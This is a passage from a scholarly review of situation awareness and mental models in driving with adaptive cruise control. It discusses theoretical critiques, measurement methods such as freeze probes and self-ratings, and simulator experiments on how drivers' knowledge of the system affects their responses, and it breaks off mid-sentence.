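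But the same paper reports that the driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He looked at the lights and did not perceive that they were flashing. A stored expectation would help explain this, unlike the reports and budgets alone. Distributed awareness also has its own version of the two layers. Stanton and colleagues distinguish *genotype* schemata, which people develop through experience with tasks, from *phenotype* schemata, which become active while they perform one.

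Endsley argues that equipment can be a source of awareness but can't itself be aware of anything. For her, awareness includes only information that the decision maker knows about. She also worries that researchers could call a system's awareness sufficient just because someone or something in it has the information. Defenders of the systems view answer that this misunderstands emergence, since the information also has to reach whoever needs it. Much of this dispute is about the word "awareness". A car's sensor can clearly hold information that the driver lacks, whether or not that counts as awareness.

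If awareness belongs to individuals, a researcher should be able to predict most of a team's performance from the accuracy of each member's picture. If it is emergent, also knowing about the exchanges between members should improve that prediction considerably, even among teams whose members have equally accurate pictures. Stanton and colleagues themselves recommend choosing a theory to suit the problem, with individual theories for stable tasks that one person performs to a known standard. Driving with ACC is closer to that case than running an airline or a railroad, although it is less scripted than a preflight checklist.

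### The charge of circular explanation

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that researchers who treat situation awareness as an object inside a person may end up presenting it as its own cause. An investigator might say, for example, that a driver braked late because she had lost situation awareness, and then cite the late braking as evidence that she had lost it. Flach thought the term was useful for describing a phenomenon, but not for explaining one.

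Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made a similar case against much of the field. Their main example was the supposed complacency of people who work with automation. They argued that terms like "complacency" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended studying characteristics of people's performance instead of uncertain, inferred states of mind.

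Sidney Dekker, one of the two, has also criticized the philosophy behind Endsley's theory. He argues that defining awareness as an accurate picture of the world in someone's head separates mind from world, much as Descartes did in the 17th century. This treats the mind as a mirror and leaves out the part that tools and surroundings play in thinking. Dekker also worries about the theory's practical effects, because prosecutors have used an operator's loss of awareness as evidence of neglected duty.

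In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to criticism from Dekker, Hollnagel and David Woods. They cited a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can test claims about them. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance, since a pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still fly badly, or fly well by luck. Dekker was not persuaded by the number of studies, arguing that a popular model creates demand for data and sets the standards for judging them. In a 2015 reply, Endsley attributed most of the criticism to misunderstandings of her model, and Wickens agreed with her list of fallacies.

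Dekker is right that many studies don't make a concept sound, but the two-layer account can avoid circular reasoning. A researcher can ask a driver before the drive whether ACC detects motorcycles, and use the answer to predict a late reaction. If stored knowledge matters, the answer should improve a prediction based on the road, the displays and the driver's past driving, but it shouldn't if the critics are right that inferred beliefs add nothing.

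The critics' own explanations sometimes depend on what people knew. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people as machine parts, and discuss two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in which software pushed the nose down. Pilots and airlines did not know that this software existed. Hollnagel and Dekker criticize the manufacturer for insisting that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. That seems fair, but their explanation depends on a gap in the pilots' mental models, which an investigator can identify without blaming the pilots for it.

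### Too many overlapping constructs

Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological constructs in driving automation*, found that writers often used several names for what seemed to be one thing. They wanted to update Stanton and Young's model of the driver, so they searched the literature on automated driving for every pair of 15 psychological constructs, such as trust, stress and attention. Their 315 searches found 43 articles that linked at least two of the constructs. Mental workload was also called driver workload, cognitive load and mental demand, and mental models were also called mental representations, conceptual models and mental theories. Heikoop and colleagues call this *construct proliferation*, which means treating two closely correlated variables as different when they are really the same.

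The term "mental model" can also refer to two different things. Heikoop and colleagues describe a mental model as "a dynamic representation of the world" and cite both Johnson-Laird, whose mental models are momentary, and Norman, whose mental models are lasting. A study that uses this description could therefore be measuring either what people understand in the moment or their lasting knowledge.

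They suggest checking constructs with the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a method that Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. A researcher measures each construct in at least two ways. Two measures of the same construct should correlate strongly, even if one is a questionnaire and the other a driving task. Measures of different constructs should correlate more weakly, even if both are questionnaires. Suppose drivers' scores on a quiz about ACC correlate more strongly with their scores on a quiz about the current traffic than with how accurately they predict what ACC will do in a set of videos. The quizzes may then mostly measure skill at taking quizzes.

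### What would justify keeping two layers

Low correlations alone wouldn't show that one layer feeds the other. Researchers would also have to change each layer separately and find different effects. For ACC and the motorcycle, the two-layer account implies the following pattern.

| Change | General knowledge of ACC | Reading of the current mode | Prediction of what ACC will do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
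| Tell the driver that ACC may miss motorcycles | Improves | Stays the same | Improves |
| Make the mode symbol easier to read | Stays the same | Improves | Improves only if she had the mode wrong |

The real pattern would probably be less clear, because a mental model also affects where a driver looks. A driver who has just learned about motorcycles may look at the dashboard more often and so read the mode better. The researchers would therefore have to compare drivers who looked at the same things for about the same time.

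Researchers would also need to test whether expectations explain the change in drivers' actions. Drivers who know about motorcycles should brake earlier because they expect ACC to fail, so the extra knowledge should make little difference among drivers with the same expectation. The lesson should also still help on another road a week later, whereas a clearer symbol would help only in cars that have it. If the lesson changed when people braked but not what they expected, or if a single score for "understanding" predicted their braking as well as separate scores for the mental model and the situation model, researchers would have little reason to distinguish the two.

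## How the link between the two layers is measured and tested

To test whether stored knowledge shapes what a driver understands in the moment, researchers have to measure the two separately. A single score can't distinguish drivers who don't know how adaptive cruise control (ACC) works from drivers who didn't notice what it was doing. Researchers usually measure the mental model before or after a drive and the situation model during it.

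### Questionnaires, card sorting and concept maps

The simplest measure of a mental model is a knowledge questionnaire. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, asked people to judge whether statements about automated driving were accurate. For ACC, a statement might be "The system brakes for every motorcycle ahead." Such answers are easy to score and compare across hundreds of drivers. But someone who guesses on 20 true-or-false statements will get about 10 right, so it helps to offer "I don't know" as an answer or to ask people how sure they are. Confidence also matters because a driver who wrongly believes that ACC detects motorcycles is probably in more danger if she is certain of it.

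A single total score can also obscure the difference between wrong beliefs and missing knowledge. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, used a questionnaire that assesses accuracy and completeness separately. A driver who answers three of ten questions correctly and admits that she doesn't know the other seven has an accurate but incomplete model. She may be safer than a driver who answers five correctly and is confidently wrong on the other five.

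A questionnaire covers only the beliefs its author thought of. In *card sorting*, a person groups cards that name parts of a system or situations it might meet. If a driver puts "motorcycle" and "bicycle" in one pile and "truck" and "car" in another, and explains that ACC sees big things, she reveals a belief that the researcher might never have asked about. A *concept map* is a person's drawing of how the parts are related, with a label on each link, for example "mud *blocks* sensor". In the *structure-laying technique*, an interviewer writes the person's ideas on cards, and the two of them discuss and arrange the cards until the person agrees that the layout matches what she thinks.

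According to Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, qualitative methods are better at capturing individual differences and how a model develops, while quantitative methods allow statistical comparison. Researchers can score a map by counting its correct links, but two drivers with 12 correct links each get the same score even if only one of them knows about the mud.

### Freeze probes, live probes and self-ratings

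The standard method for measuring the situation model is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher pauses a simulation at a moment the person can't predict, blanks the displays and asks about the current situation. With ACC, the researcher might test perception ("What is the set speed?"), comprehension ("Why are you driving slower than that?") and projection ("What will your car do if the van exits?"). The researcher then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

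*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 earlier reviews, covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It recommends SAGAT as the best current method, but only if researchers follow its rules. The simulation should run for at least three minutes before the first freeze, and later freezes should come at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers also shouldn't add up the scores for perception, comprehension and projection. That rule is especially important for testing the two-layer account, since a driver with a faulty mental model may perceive everything correctly and get only the projection wrong.

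The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses live probes, which don't stop the task. The researcher asks one question at a time while the displays stay in view, and records the answer and how long it took. A driver can look up the set speed before she answers, so a fast reply may only mean she knows where to look. She can also put the question off until she is less busy, so the measure reflects her workload as well as her understanding.

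Self-ratings are even easier to collect. After the task, people rate their own awareness on a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). But a driver who doesn't know that ACC has missed the motorcycle also doesn't know that her picture is wrong, so her rating can't reflect the error. Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART and either kind of probe. In one study that Moens and colleagues cite, people who rated themselves higher on SART were more confident but less accurate in their answers about the situation. Self-ratings seem to measure confidence and workload more than awareness.

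### How far to trust the probes

Most of the favorable evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, including Endsley (2021), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. She calculated each method's *sensitivity*, the percentage of studies in which it detected a difference that theory predicted, for example between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as she intended. SPAM did so in 64 percent.

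There are reasons to discount these impressive numbers a little. Researchers whose probes detected nothing may have been less likely to publish. Using SAGAT "as intended" also included having enough participants, which would make any measure more sensitive. Endsley was evaluating her own invention, although many different researchers conducted the studies she reviewed.

Other reviews are less favorable. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a 2023 review of 15 instruments, found no high-quality evidence that any of them fully covered what it was supposed to measure. It classed all 15 as promising but recommended none as the most suitable. Moens and colleagues also report a study of nursing students in which SAGAT's internal consistency, or how well its questions agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers often want at least 0.7. Low agreement isn't necessarily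 a flaw here, though, because a driver can know her speed without knowing what is behind her.

Freezing a simulation might also change the awareness it is supposed to measure. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, while 6 of 15 found these problems with SPAM. The SAGAT results are reassuring, but its questions could still improve performance. A driver who has just answered "Has the sensor detected the motorcycle?" may start to wonder, and watch the gap more closely when the simulation resumes. Moens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether freezes alter awareness.

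Many researchers validate other tools by comparing them with SAGAT, so SAGAT's faults can carry over to those tools. Another way to validate a tool is to change what people can perceive and see whether the score changes. *Assessing Situation Awareness while Driving with Automation* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which 41 people used automated driving in a simulator under four conditions. In one, the scenery went black while the car drove itself. A tool that gives drivers the same score with and without a view of the road can't be measuring what they know about the traffic.

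### Eyes and brains

Eye tracking continuously records where a person looks, without requiring questions. Ten studies in the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover compared it with SAGAT or a variant, and only four found a significant correlation. A driver can look at a motorcycle and still expect ACC to brake for it. Eye tracking is therefore a poor measure of the whole situation model, but it is a useful control in tests of the two-layer account because researchers can use it to compare drivers who looked at the same things.

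Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried to measure awareness from brain activity. Participants did a multi-part computer task at three levels of difficulty and also spent a period only monitoring automation. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) in 29 people and used light to measure changes in the brain's blood oxygen in 24. They also measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants to rate their workload.

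An EEG index of engagement, recorded at the back of the head, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty and performance. The blood-oxygen measure did not correlate with SAGAT scores. Awareness was about half as high when people only monitored the task as when they did it themselves, which is consistent with the concern that supervising a machine reduces people's understanding of the situation. The researchers could use EEG to distinguish monitoring from doing the task with 76 percent accuracy. If three quarters of the data came from the three active conditions, always guessing "active" would be about as accurate, so the strength of this result depends on how the researchers balanced the data.

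This study shows only a correlation between the EEG index and SAGAT scores, so any flaws in the SAGAT probes also affect the EEG measure. Engagement may also be the wrong measure for the problem the two-layer account describes. The driver who watches the motorcycle and waits for ACC to brake could be fully engaged. A drop in the index might identify the driver with the phone, but there is no reason to think it would reveal a false belief about the sensor.

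### Remembered or filled in

A freeze probe is supposed to measure a person's current picture, but people can sometimes answer it from general knowledge. Suppose ACC is active during 90 percent of the freezes in an experiment. A driver who never looks at the dashboard and always answers "active" will be right 90 percent of the time. If *p* is the proportion of freezes at which a driver really knows the mode, and *d* is how often her default answer is right when she doesn't, her score will be

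score = *p* + (1 − *p*) · *d*, so *p* = (score − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, a score of 95 percent means she knew the mode at only half of the freezes. To avoid this, a researcher can freeze the simulation more often when the usual answer is wrong, such as just after ACC drops into standby.

In *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (1997) asked controllers directly where their answers came from. Eighteen experienced controllers, all instructors, handled simulated traffic in 30-minute scenarios. Each scenario stopped three times, and the controllers turned away from the displays to answer questions about particular aircraft. After each answer, they said whether they *remembered* the information or *knew* it from past experience. A controller might know that a Southwest flight is a Boeing 737, for instance, because all of Southwest's aircraft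 are. The controllers themselves added a third category, "guess".

| Source of the answer | Share of answers | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remembered | 72% | 66% |
| Known from experience | 8% | 27% |
| Guessed | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that controllers said they remembered about nine in ten of their correct answers, so the probes mostly measured their current picture, as they should. But controllers said they remembered 94 percent of their answers about altitude and only 44 percent of those about ground speed. A researcher who asks mainly about speed would be measuring a good deal of stored knowledge and guesswork.

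The "known" answers were surprisingly poor, given how much Endsley's theory relies on experts' default values. One reason may be that controllers used defaults only for aircraft they had paid little attention to. The controllers also labeled their own answers, and one who filled in a default without noticing would probably say she remembered it, so some of the wrong "remembered" answers may have been defaults. Gronlund and colleagues add that the experiment's focus on memory may have led controllers to label more answers as remembered, and that the controllers were generally overconfident.

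Their map test shows that a skilled operator can know some parts of a situation much better than others. The controllers recalled 90 percent of the aircraft on the screen and placed 84 percent of those within about 8 nautical miles of their real positions, but they correctly answered only 42 percent of the questions about information other than altitude. A low score may mean that someone has sensibly ignored a detail, so researchers need to know the job well enough to ask about the details that matter.

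### Recall, training and performance

In 1997, Richard Mogford studied the link between the layers by comparing how well air traffic trainees recalled the traffic with their training scores. Training presumably builds the mental model, so if that model structures trainees' understanding of the current traffic, those who learn more should recall the traffic better. Moens and colleagues likewise report positive correlations between SAGAT scores and knowledge.

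These results are only correlations. A trainee with a good memory could remember both her lessons and the aircraft on her screen, even if the lessons did nothing for her understanding of the traffic. Training scores are also an imperfect measure of what she knows, because they reflect how well she does the job, including speaking clearly on the radio and staying calm. A better test would be to give randomly chosen trainees an extra lesson and see whether it improved their recall of the aircraft it covered.

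Using performance as the outcome creates another difficulty, because people who understand the situation better don't reliably perform better. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and performance, so differences in awareness were associated with only about 7 percent (0.26²) of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly vary widely, from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and reports a moderate association.

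Suppose drivers' knowledge of ACC correlates 0.5 with their picture of the situation, and that picture correlates 0.26 with their performance. If knowledge affects performance only through the picture, the correlation between knowledge and performance should be about 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13. A researcher would need roughly 460 drivers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An experiment with 40 drivers could easily miss that correlation even if the two-layer account were right. The experiment would have a better chance of finding an effect of knowledge if it also measured what drivers expected to happen, because their expectations are one step closer to their knowledge than their performance is.

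### Inferring one layer from the other

Some researchers have tried to infer a person's mental model from awareness measures. They reason that if a situation model is a mental model with the current values filled in, many situation models from different moments should reveal the general pattern behind them. After 50 freezes, a researcher might notice that a driver expects her car to slow behind cars, trucks and motorcycles, and conclude that her stored rule is "ACC slows for whatever is ahead."

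In 1997, Endsley, English and Sundararajan used snapshots of fighter pilots' situation awareness to rebuild a model of the pilots' expertise. The study shows that the two-layer account is consistent with what pilots report, and that the method may be useful for recording expertise that people find hard to put into words. But it isn't evidence that a stored model produced the snapshots, because the method assumes that one did. A pilot who had memorized hundreds of separate cases could produce much the same pattern.

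A test of the link is circular if a researcher infers a driver's mental model from the driver's answers during freezes and then reports that the model predicts those same answers. The researcher could avoid this by using the inferred model to predict answers in situations the driver hasn't met yet, or by checking it against a questionnaire from before the drive.

Questions about projection can cause the same problem to a lesser degree, because answering them requires both layers. For example, if ACC has failed to detect a motorcycle, it will not slow down.

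| Question | Saw the motorcycle, but thinks ACC always detects them | Knows that ACC can miss motorcycles, but didn't see this one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the drive: "Can ACC miss a motorcycle?" | Wrong | Right |
| During a freeze: "What is ahead of you?" | Right | Wrong |
| During a freeze: "Will your car slow down?" | Wrong ("yes") | Right ("no") |

The driver who didn't see the motorcycle answers the last question correctly, but for the wrong reason. She thinks the road is empty, so she expects the car to hold its speed, and it will. Judged on projection alone, she would appear to have the better situation model. Only the other two questions show what is wrong with each driver's model.

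In 2021, Zhang, Kaber and Zahabi inferred people's mental models from their awareness scores and tested the results against separate measures. Participants watched videos of two detective stories while playing a simple shooting game. The researchers measured their awareness of the story during the video, and afterwards gave them a knowledge test and asked them to draw concept maps. They used *fuzzy inference* on the awareness scores to assign people to three types of mental model: a plain list of story elements, elements grouped by importance, and an organized network. In fuzzy inference, a score can belong partly to several categories, such as 0.7 "high" and 0.3 "medium".

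The inferred type helped predict how people did on the knowledge test but did not correlate significantly with their concept maps. Zhang and colleagues interpret the two methods as complementary, which is possible. But two measures of the same thing should agree to some extent, so at least one of them may have been measuring something else.

The knowledge test was separate from the awareness measure, so the correlation wasn't guaranteed. But it provides little evidence about the link between the layers. Research on reading would class people's understanding of one detective story as a situation model, because it concerns particular characters and events. The experiment therefore related people's understanding of a story while they watched it to their knowledge of the same story afterwards. A closer parallel to ACC would measure what people know about detective stories *in general* before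 the video starts, and test whether that predicts when they suspect the butler.

### A false picture planted on purpose

Correlations can't show which layer affects the other, so some experimenters have changed what people believe. In *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control* (Jones, 1997), controllers working in a realistic simulation received misinformation, followed by cues that should have made them realize something was wrong. Jones was interested in errors in which people perceive all the relevant information correctly but misunderstand it.

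The cues differed in how they related to the controllers' schemata. In an invented example, a controller wrongly believes that an aircraft is about to land at a nearby airport.

- An *unexpected* cue is something that shouldn't happen if she is right, such as the pilot asking to climb.
- A *missing expected* cue is something that should happen but doesn't. The pilot never asks to descend.
- A *bizarre* cue makes no sense at all on her interpretation. The pilot reports seeing a coastline 500 miles away.
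- An *irrelevant* cue reveals the error through a detail she doesn't connect with landing, such as the name of an airline that doesn't serve the airport.

Bizarre cues affected the controllers' awareness more than irrelevant ones did. Jones found no difference in effect between the absence of expected events and the occurrence of unexpected ones. Jones and Endsley (2000) report the same pattern in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*. They had predicted that unexpected events would work better than the absence of expected ones, but the results did not support this.

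On the definitions used here, the planted error was in the controllers' situation models. The misinformation concerned the traffic in one simulation, and nothing suggests that it changed what they knew about aircraft, airspace or procedures. They were like the driver who understands both kinds of cruise control but has the wrong one switched on. The classification isn't obvious, because Jones and Endsley describe such errors as misinterpretations based on a person's "current mental model of a situation", a phrase that combines the two layers.

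The experiment is good causal evidence about the momentary layer because the experimenter supplied the misinformation. The controllers' general knowledge was presumably sound, yet Jones stresses how hard the resulting errors were to prevent. Better training alone may therefore not prevent such errors.

The evidence about stored knowledge is less direct, because Jones varied the cues and not what the controllers knew. Bizarre and irrelevant cues differ in how they relate to what a controller has learned, so the better result for bizarre cues suggests that stored expectations help people notice mistakes. But a bizarre message may just be more striking, whatever the listener knows about air traffic.

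To plant an error in the stored layer, an experimenter would have to teach some controllers a false general rule, for instance that a certain type of aircraft always climbs quickly. Those controllers should keep making wrong predictions about different aircraft of that type until they correct the rule, whereas a controller who discovers that she was wrong about one aircraft's destination has no reason to repeat the mistake in the next scenario.

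### Measuring both layers in one drive

Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024) proposed the most direct comparison of the two layers in driving. They would measure each driver's general mental model with the structure-laying technique, then have the driver complete one continuous drive in a simulator. The car would switch between no automation, SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks them to take over. Drivers would play games on their phones whenever the level allowed it. Shortly before each change of level, the simulation would pause for SAGAT questions. The researchers would also record where drivers looked, how quickly they reacted, and how they braked and steered.

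The plan has several strengths. It uses a different method for each layer, which avoids circular reasoning, and it measures the mental model first. It also tests reaction time separately, so the researchers wouldn't mistake a driver's quick reflexes for good understanding.

Some details of the plan would make the results harder to interpret. Drivers would get a short introduction to the controls after the researchers had measured their mental models, so the measurement would be out of date when the drive began. The questions just before each change of level might also alert drivers and make them react faster than on a normal trip. More fundamentally, the study could show only a correlation, even with its questionnaires about experience, because it would compare drivers who arrived with different mental models. People who know a lot about automated cars may also be keener or more experienced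 drivers.

Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth had not yet tested the method in 2024, and results from it don't seem to have appeared since. In their 2025 study, 29 drivers drove on a German motorway with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. They questioned the drivers before they knew anything about the system, after a short video and after the drive, but only about their general mental models. For *Learning the Limits* (2026), Schwindt-Drews, Abendroth and Loch randomly assigned 36 drivers to a video about a Level 3 system's functions or to one that also explained its limits. They then measured the accuracy of the drivers' mental models and their confidence. Neither study measured situation awareness. The 2026 study could have tested whether a change in the stored layer *causes* a change in the momentary one if the videos had been followed by a simulated drive with a few freezes to measure situation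 awareness.

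## Driving experiments that vary what people know about the system

To test whether knowledge of a machine changes how people handle it, researchers need drivers who know different things but face the same situation. They can pick people whose knowledge already differs, teach people different things, or do both. Teaching makes for the stronger test, but a lesson may also make people warier or more trusting, as well as changing what they know.

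### Strong and weak mental models of ACC

In 2020, Gaspar and colleagues used both methods, with the simulated Toyota RAV4 system described earlier. They first asked 231 people four multiple-choice questions about ACC. The 80 people who got at most one right could join a "weak" group, and the 60 who got at least three right could join a "strong" group. They excluded the 91 who got two right, and ended up with 39 drivers in each group.

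The researchers then widened the gap in what the two groups knew. The weak group saw bullet points on how to turn ACC on, set the speed and turn it off. The strong group saw diagrams from the owner's manual and a detailed account of what ACC does and where it fails. During a 20-minute practice drive, the researcher in the car also answered the two groups' questions differently. A driver in the strong group might learn that the radar detects only what is directly in front, while one in the weak group got basic instructions.

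On a test after the practice drive, the strong group averaged 93 percent and the weak group 66 percent. The groups differed most on ACC's limits, where they scored 92 and 47 percent. Many of the questions were true-or-false, so the weak group did little better on the limits than guessing. Yet 36 of its 39 members said their knowledge of ACC had improved.

Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes and met six events in the same order. There was usually traffic in the left lane, so drivers couldn't simply swerve around a hazard. They could deactivate ACC by braking or using the lever.

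| Event | What ACC did | Strong group compared with weak group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a vehicle at 30 mph | Slowed down | Deactivated ACC more often, but no sooner |
| 2. The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle | Missed it and sped up to 70 mph | Deactivated ACC more often; 2 drivers hit the motorcycle, against 5 in the weak group |
| 3. The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a work zone | Did not react | Nearly everyone in both groups deactivated ACC; no collisions |
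| 4. A faster car merges in front | Nothing that called for the driver to step in | Not compared |
| 5. A slow truck is in the next lane on a curve | Was meant to slow down for it by mistake | Not compared, because ACC behaved inconsistently |
| 6. The car ahead drifts toward the shoulder | Lost track of it and sped up to 70 mph | About as likely to deactivate ACC; 1 driver hit the car, against none in the weak group |

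In the three events that ACC missed (2, 3 and 6), drivers in the weak group took longer to deactivate it than those in the strong group, though the evidence for this is borderline (*p* = .07). They also came closer to the hazard, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger (*p* = .04). Among drivers who left ACC on and had to steer around the motorcycle or the drifting car, the weak group seemed slower to change lanes, but that could easily be chance (*p* = .11). The difference in collisions, five in the weak group and three in the strong group, could also easily be chance.

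*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020), the sponsor's summary of the study, states the results more confidently. It says that drivers with weak mental models came "much closer" to the hazards, and it reports without qualification that they were slower to deactivate the system.

The comparison of deactivation times might also understate the effect of knowledge. It leaves out drivers who never deactivated ACC, who made up between a quarter and half of the drivers in events 2 and 6. In the motorcycle event, more of them were in the weak group. If they were the drivers who trusted ACC most, the comparison omits the people whom ignorance affected most.

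People with higher test scores also tended to deactivate ACC faster in these three events. The correlations were between −0.31 and −0.36, so scores accounted for roughly 10 to 13 percent of the variation in times. The correlations would probably be weaker among ordinary drivers, because the study left out people with middling knowledge, which tends to inflate a correlation. In event 1, when ACC did slow down, scores did not predict deactivation time (*p* = .91).

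### Knowledge or caution?

The strong group had read a lot about how ACC can fail, which may have made them wary of it in general. Wary drivers should take over more often whether ACC is failing or working, whereas drivers who know specifically what ACC misses should do so only when it is going to miss something.

Event 1 helps to separate the two, because ACC worked. About 76 percent of the strong group deactivated it, compared with about 57 percent of the weak group (9 and 16 drivers, respectively, left it on). The difference suggests caution, but it may also reflect knowledge. ACC can fail to detect a vehicle that is going much more slowly, and this one was 40 mph slower, so a driver who knew about that limit had good reason not to wait for ACC to respond.

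The deactivation times fit an explanation based on knowledge better. The strong group deactivated ACC faster when it missed the hazard, but no faster when it responded (*p* = .57). However, the researchers analyzed the two kinds of event separately and didn't compare the effects directly, so one result near the usual significance threshold and another far from it don't establish that the effects differ.

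The order of events is another problem. Just before encountering the motorcycle, every driver had come up behind a slow vehicle in almost the same way, and ACC had handled it. More of the weak group had left ACC on and seen it work. Some of them may have waited behind the motorcycle because of what they had just seen, regardless of their training.

Gaspar and colleagues did not measure the drivers' situation models, but inferred from the test that the two groups expected different things. In the journal version, *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2021) attribute the weak group's slower responses to uncertainty about what ACC would do. But a driver who is unsure whether ACC will brake has a reason to get her foot ready, so the slower responses may instead have come from drivers who were wrongly sure that it would. A freeze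 probe just after the motorcycle appeared, with the questions "Will your car slow down?" and "How sure are you?", could have distinguished the unsure drivers from the wrongly sure ones.

A probe could also have shown whether drivers predicted the failure or noticed it when it happened. The simulated dashboard indicated whether ACC had detected a vehicle ahead, and the test included a question about this indicator. If the strong group was better at reading the display, some drivers in it may have noticed that ACC had missed the motorcycle without having predicted that it would. In that case, their stored knowledge would have helped them find and interpret the symbol rather than predict the failure.

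### Where the drivers looked

Benson, But and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced vehicle technology*, studied the glances of 78 drivers using ACC in a simulator. These were probably the same drivers, since Gaspar, Carney and Horrey worked on both studies. Early on, in normal driving, people with more accurate mental models glanced at the road ahead more often. The difference shrank as they spent more time with the system. Mental models had less effect on where drivers looked while operating the controls, and on how long they took to operate them.

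The early difference in how often the two groups looked at the road suggests that knowledge may affect braking through attention. A driver who looks up more often will see the motorcycle sooner, even if she expects ACC to handle it. The drifting car came last, when the two groups were presumably looking at the road about equally often. If the strong group still reacted sooner to it, attention can't be the whole explanation. This argument is indirect, though, because the comparison of where drivers looked covers normal driving, and people may look around differently in an emergency.

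### Does practice with ACC help?

The strong and weak groups also differed in their experience with ACC. Eighteen of the 39 drivers in the strong group had driven a car with it, compared with three in the weak group. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what drivers already knew from what they learned in the laboratory, and suggest assigning people to training at random.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared ACC users with people who had never used it. Twenty-six drivers drove in a simulator once with ACC and once without, and each time came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane. The risk of a collision was higher with ACC, even for drivers who had used it before.

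The users' beliefs seemed to matter more. Among users, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a large negative correlation between drivers' scores for their mental model of how ACC would operate in this situation and the safety margin they kept, presumably because a higher score meant more confidence that ACC would deal with the stopped vehicle. This measure of knowledge is more directly related to what the drivers did than a general test is, because it concerns the specific limit they then encountered.

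Trust had no effect on what drivers did. After the failure, their mental models became more accurate, but their trust stayed the same. These results are useful for the two-layer account because they suggest that knowing what ACC can do is different from trusting it. But the sample was small. If half of the 26 drivers were users, a correlation would have to be at least 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have detected only a large effect. The researchers also didn't teach the users anything, so those with better mental models may have been more careful drivers anyway. And the study didn't measure what drivers thought was happening as they approached the stopped vehicle, so the result links knowledge directly to safety margins.

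A later experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, conducted in 2023 and described in its *ADAS Mental Models Fact Sheet* (2026), randomly assigned drivers to two groups. One group encountered only routine events that tested the system's limits, while the other also encountered rare ones. Random assignment avoids selection bias, but the experiment varied what drivers experienced, so their knowledge and practice changed together.

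### Training that contradicted the car

What drivers are told about a system usually matches what they experience with it, so it is hard to tell which one affects them. In a 2003 simulator experiment by Bliss and Acton, people learned how reliable their collision alarm was before driving with it. Those whose alarm was right only half the time checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving, and had fewer collisions, than those with a perfect alarm. They might have been careful because of what they had been told or because of the false alarms they heard while driving.

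Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, separated the two in a study for the US Department of Transportation. They used a real 2015 Infiniti Q50 with ACC and a modified steering system. In the better version of the system, the car stayed in the middle of the lane and took most curves by itself. In the worse version, engineers distorted the signal the car used to locate the middle of the lane, so it wandered from side to side and couldn't take curves without help.

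Each of the 96 drivers heard one of two descriptions of the steering. One said they might need to intervene "in rare circumstances", and the other said they would likely need to. Half got a car that matched the description they had heard, and half got one that contradicted it. They drove 36 miles on public roads, then made 12 runs on a closed track at 40 mph. On some runs they texted or watched a video.

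On the seventh run, the drivers faced a surprise. For half the drivers, a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to move the car onto the right-hand lane marking. For the others, the car in front swerved away and revealed another car that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph.

On public roads, drivers who had heard the favorable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever version of the car they drove. Russell and colleagues found the same effect on the track just before the surprise. Both results only just reached significance (*p* = .048), and the plausible range for the odds ratio ran from 1, meaning no effect, to more than 9. On the other track runs, the description had no reliable effect on whether drivers kept their hands off the wheel.

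The description also made no overall difference to where drivers looked. But on the track, drivers of the better car spent about 6 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road if they had heard the favorable description. In the worse car, there was no reliable difference. Perhaps people acted on the favorable description only when it seemed to match how the car drove.

Neither the description nor the car's real ability affected how long it took to resolve the surprise. This looks like a serious failure for the two-layer account, since a driver who expects good steering should be slower to correct bad steering. But the experiment was a weak test of that prediction, for several reasons:

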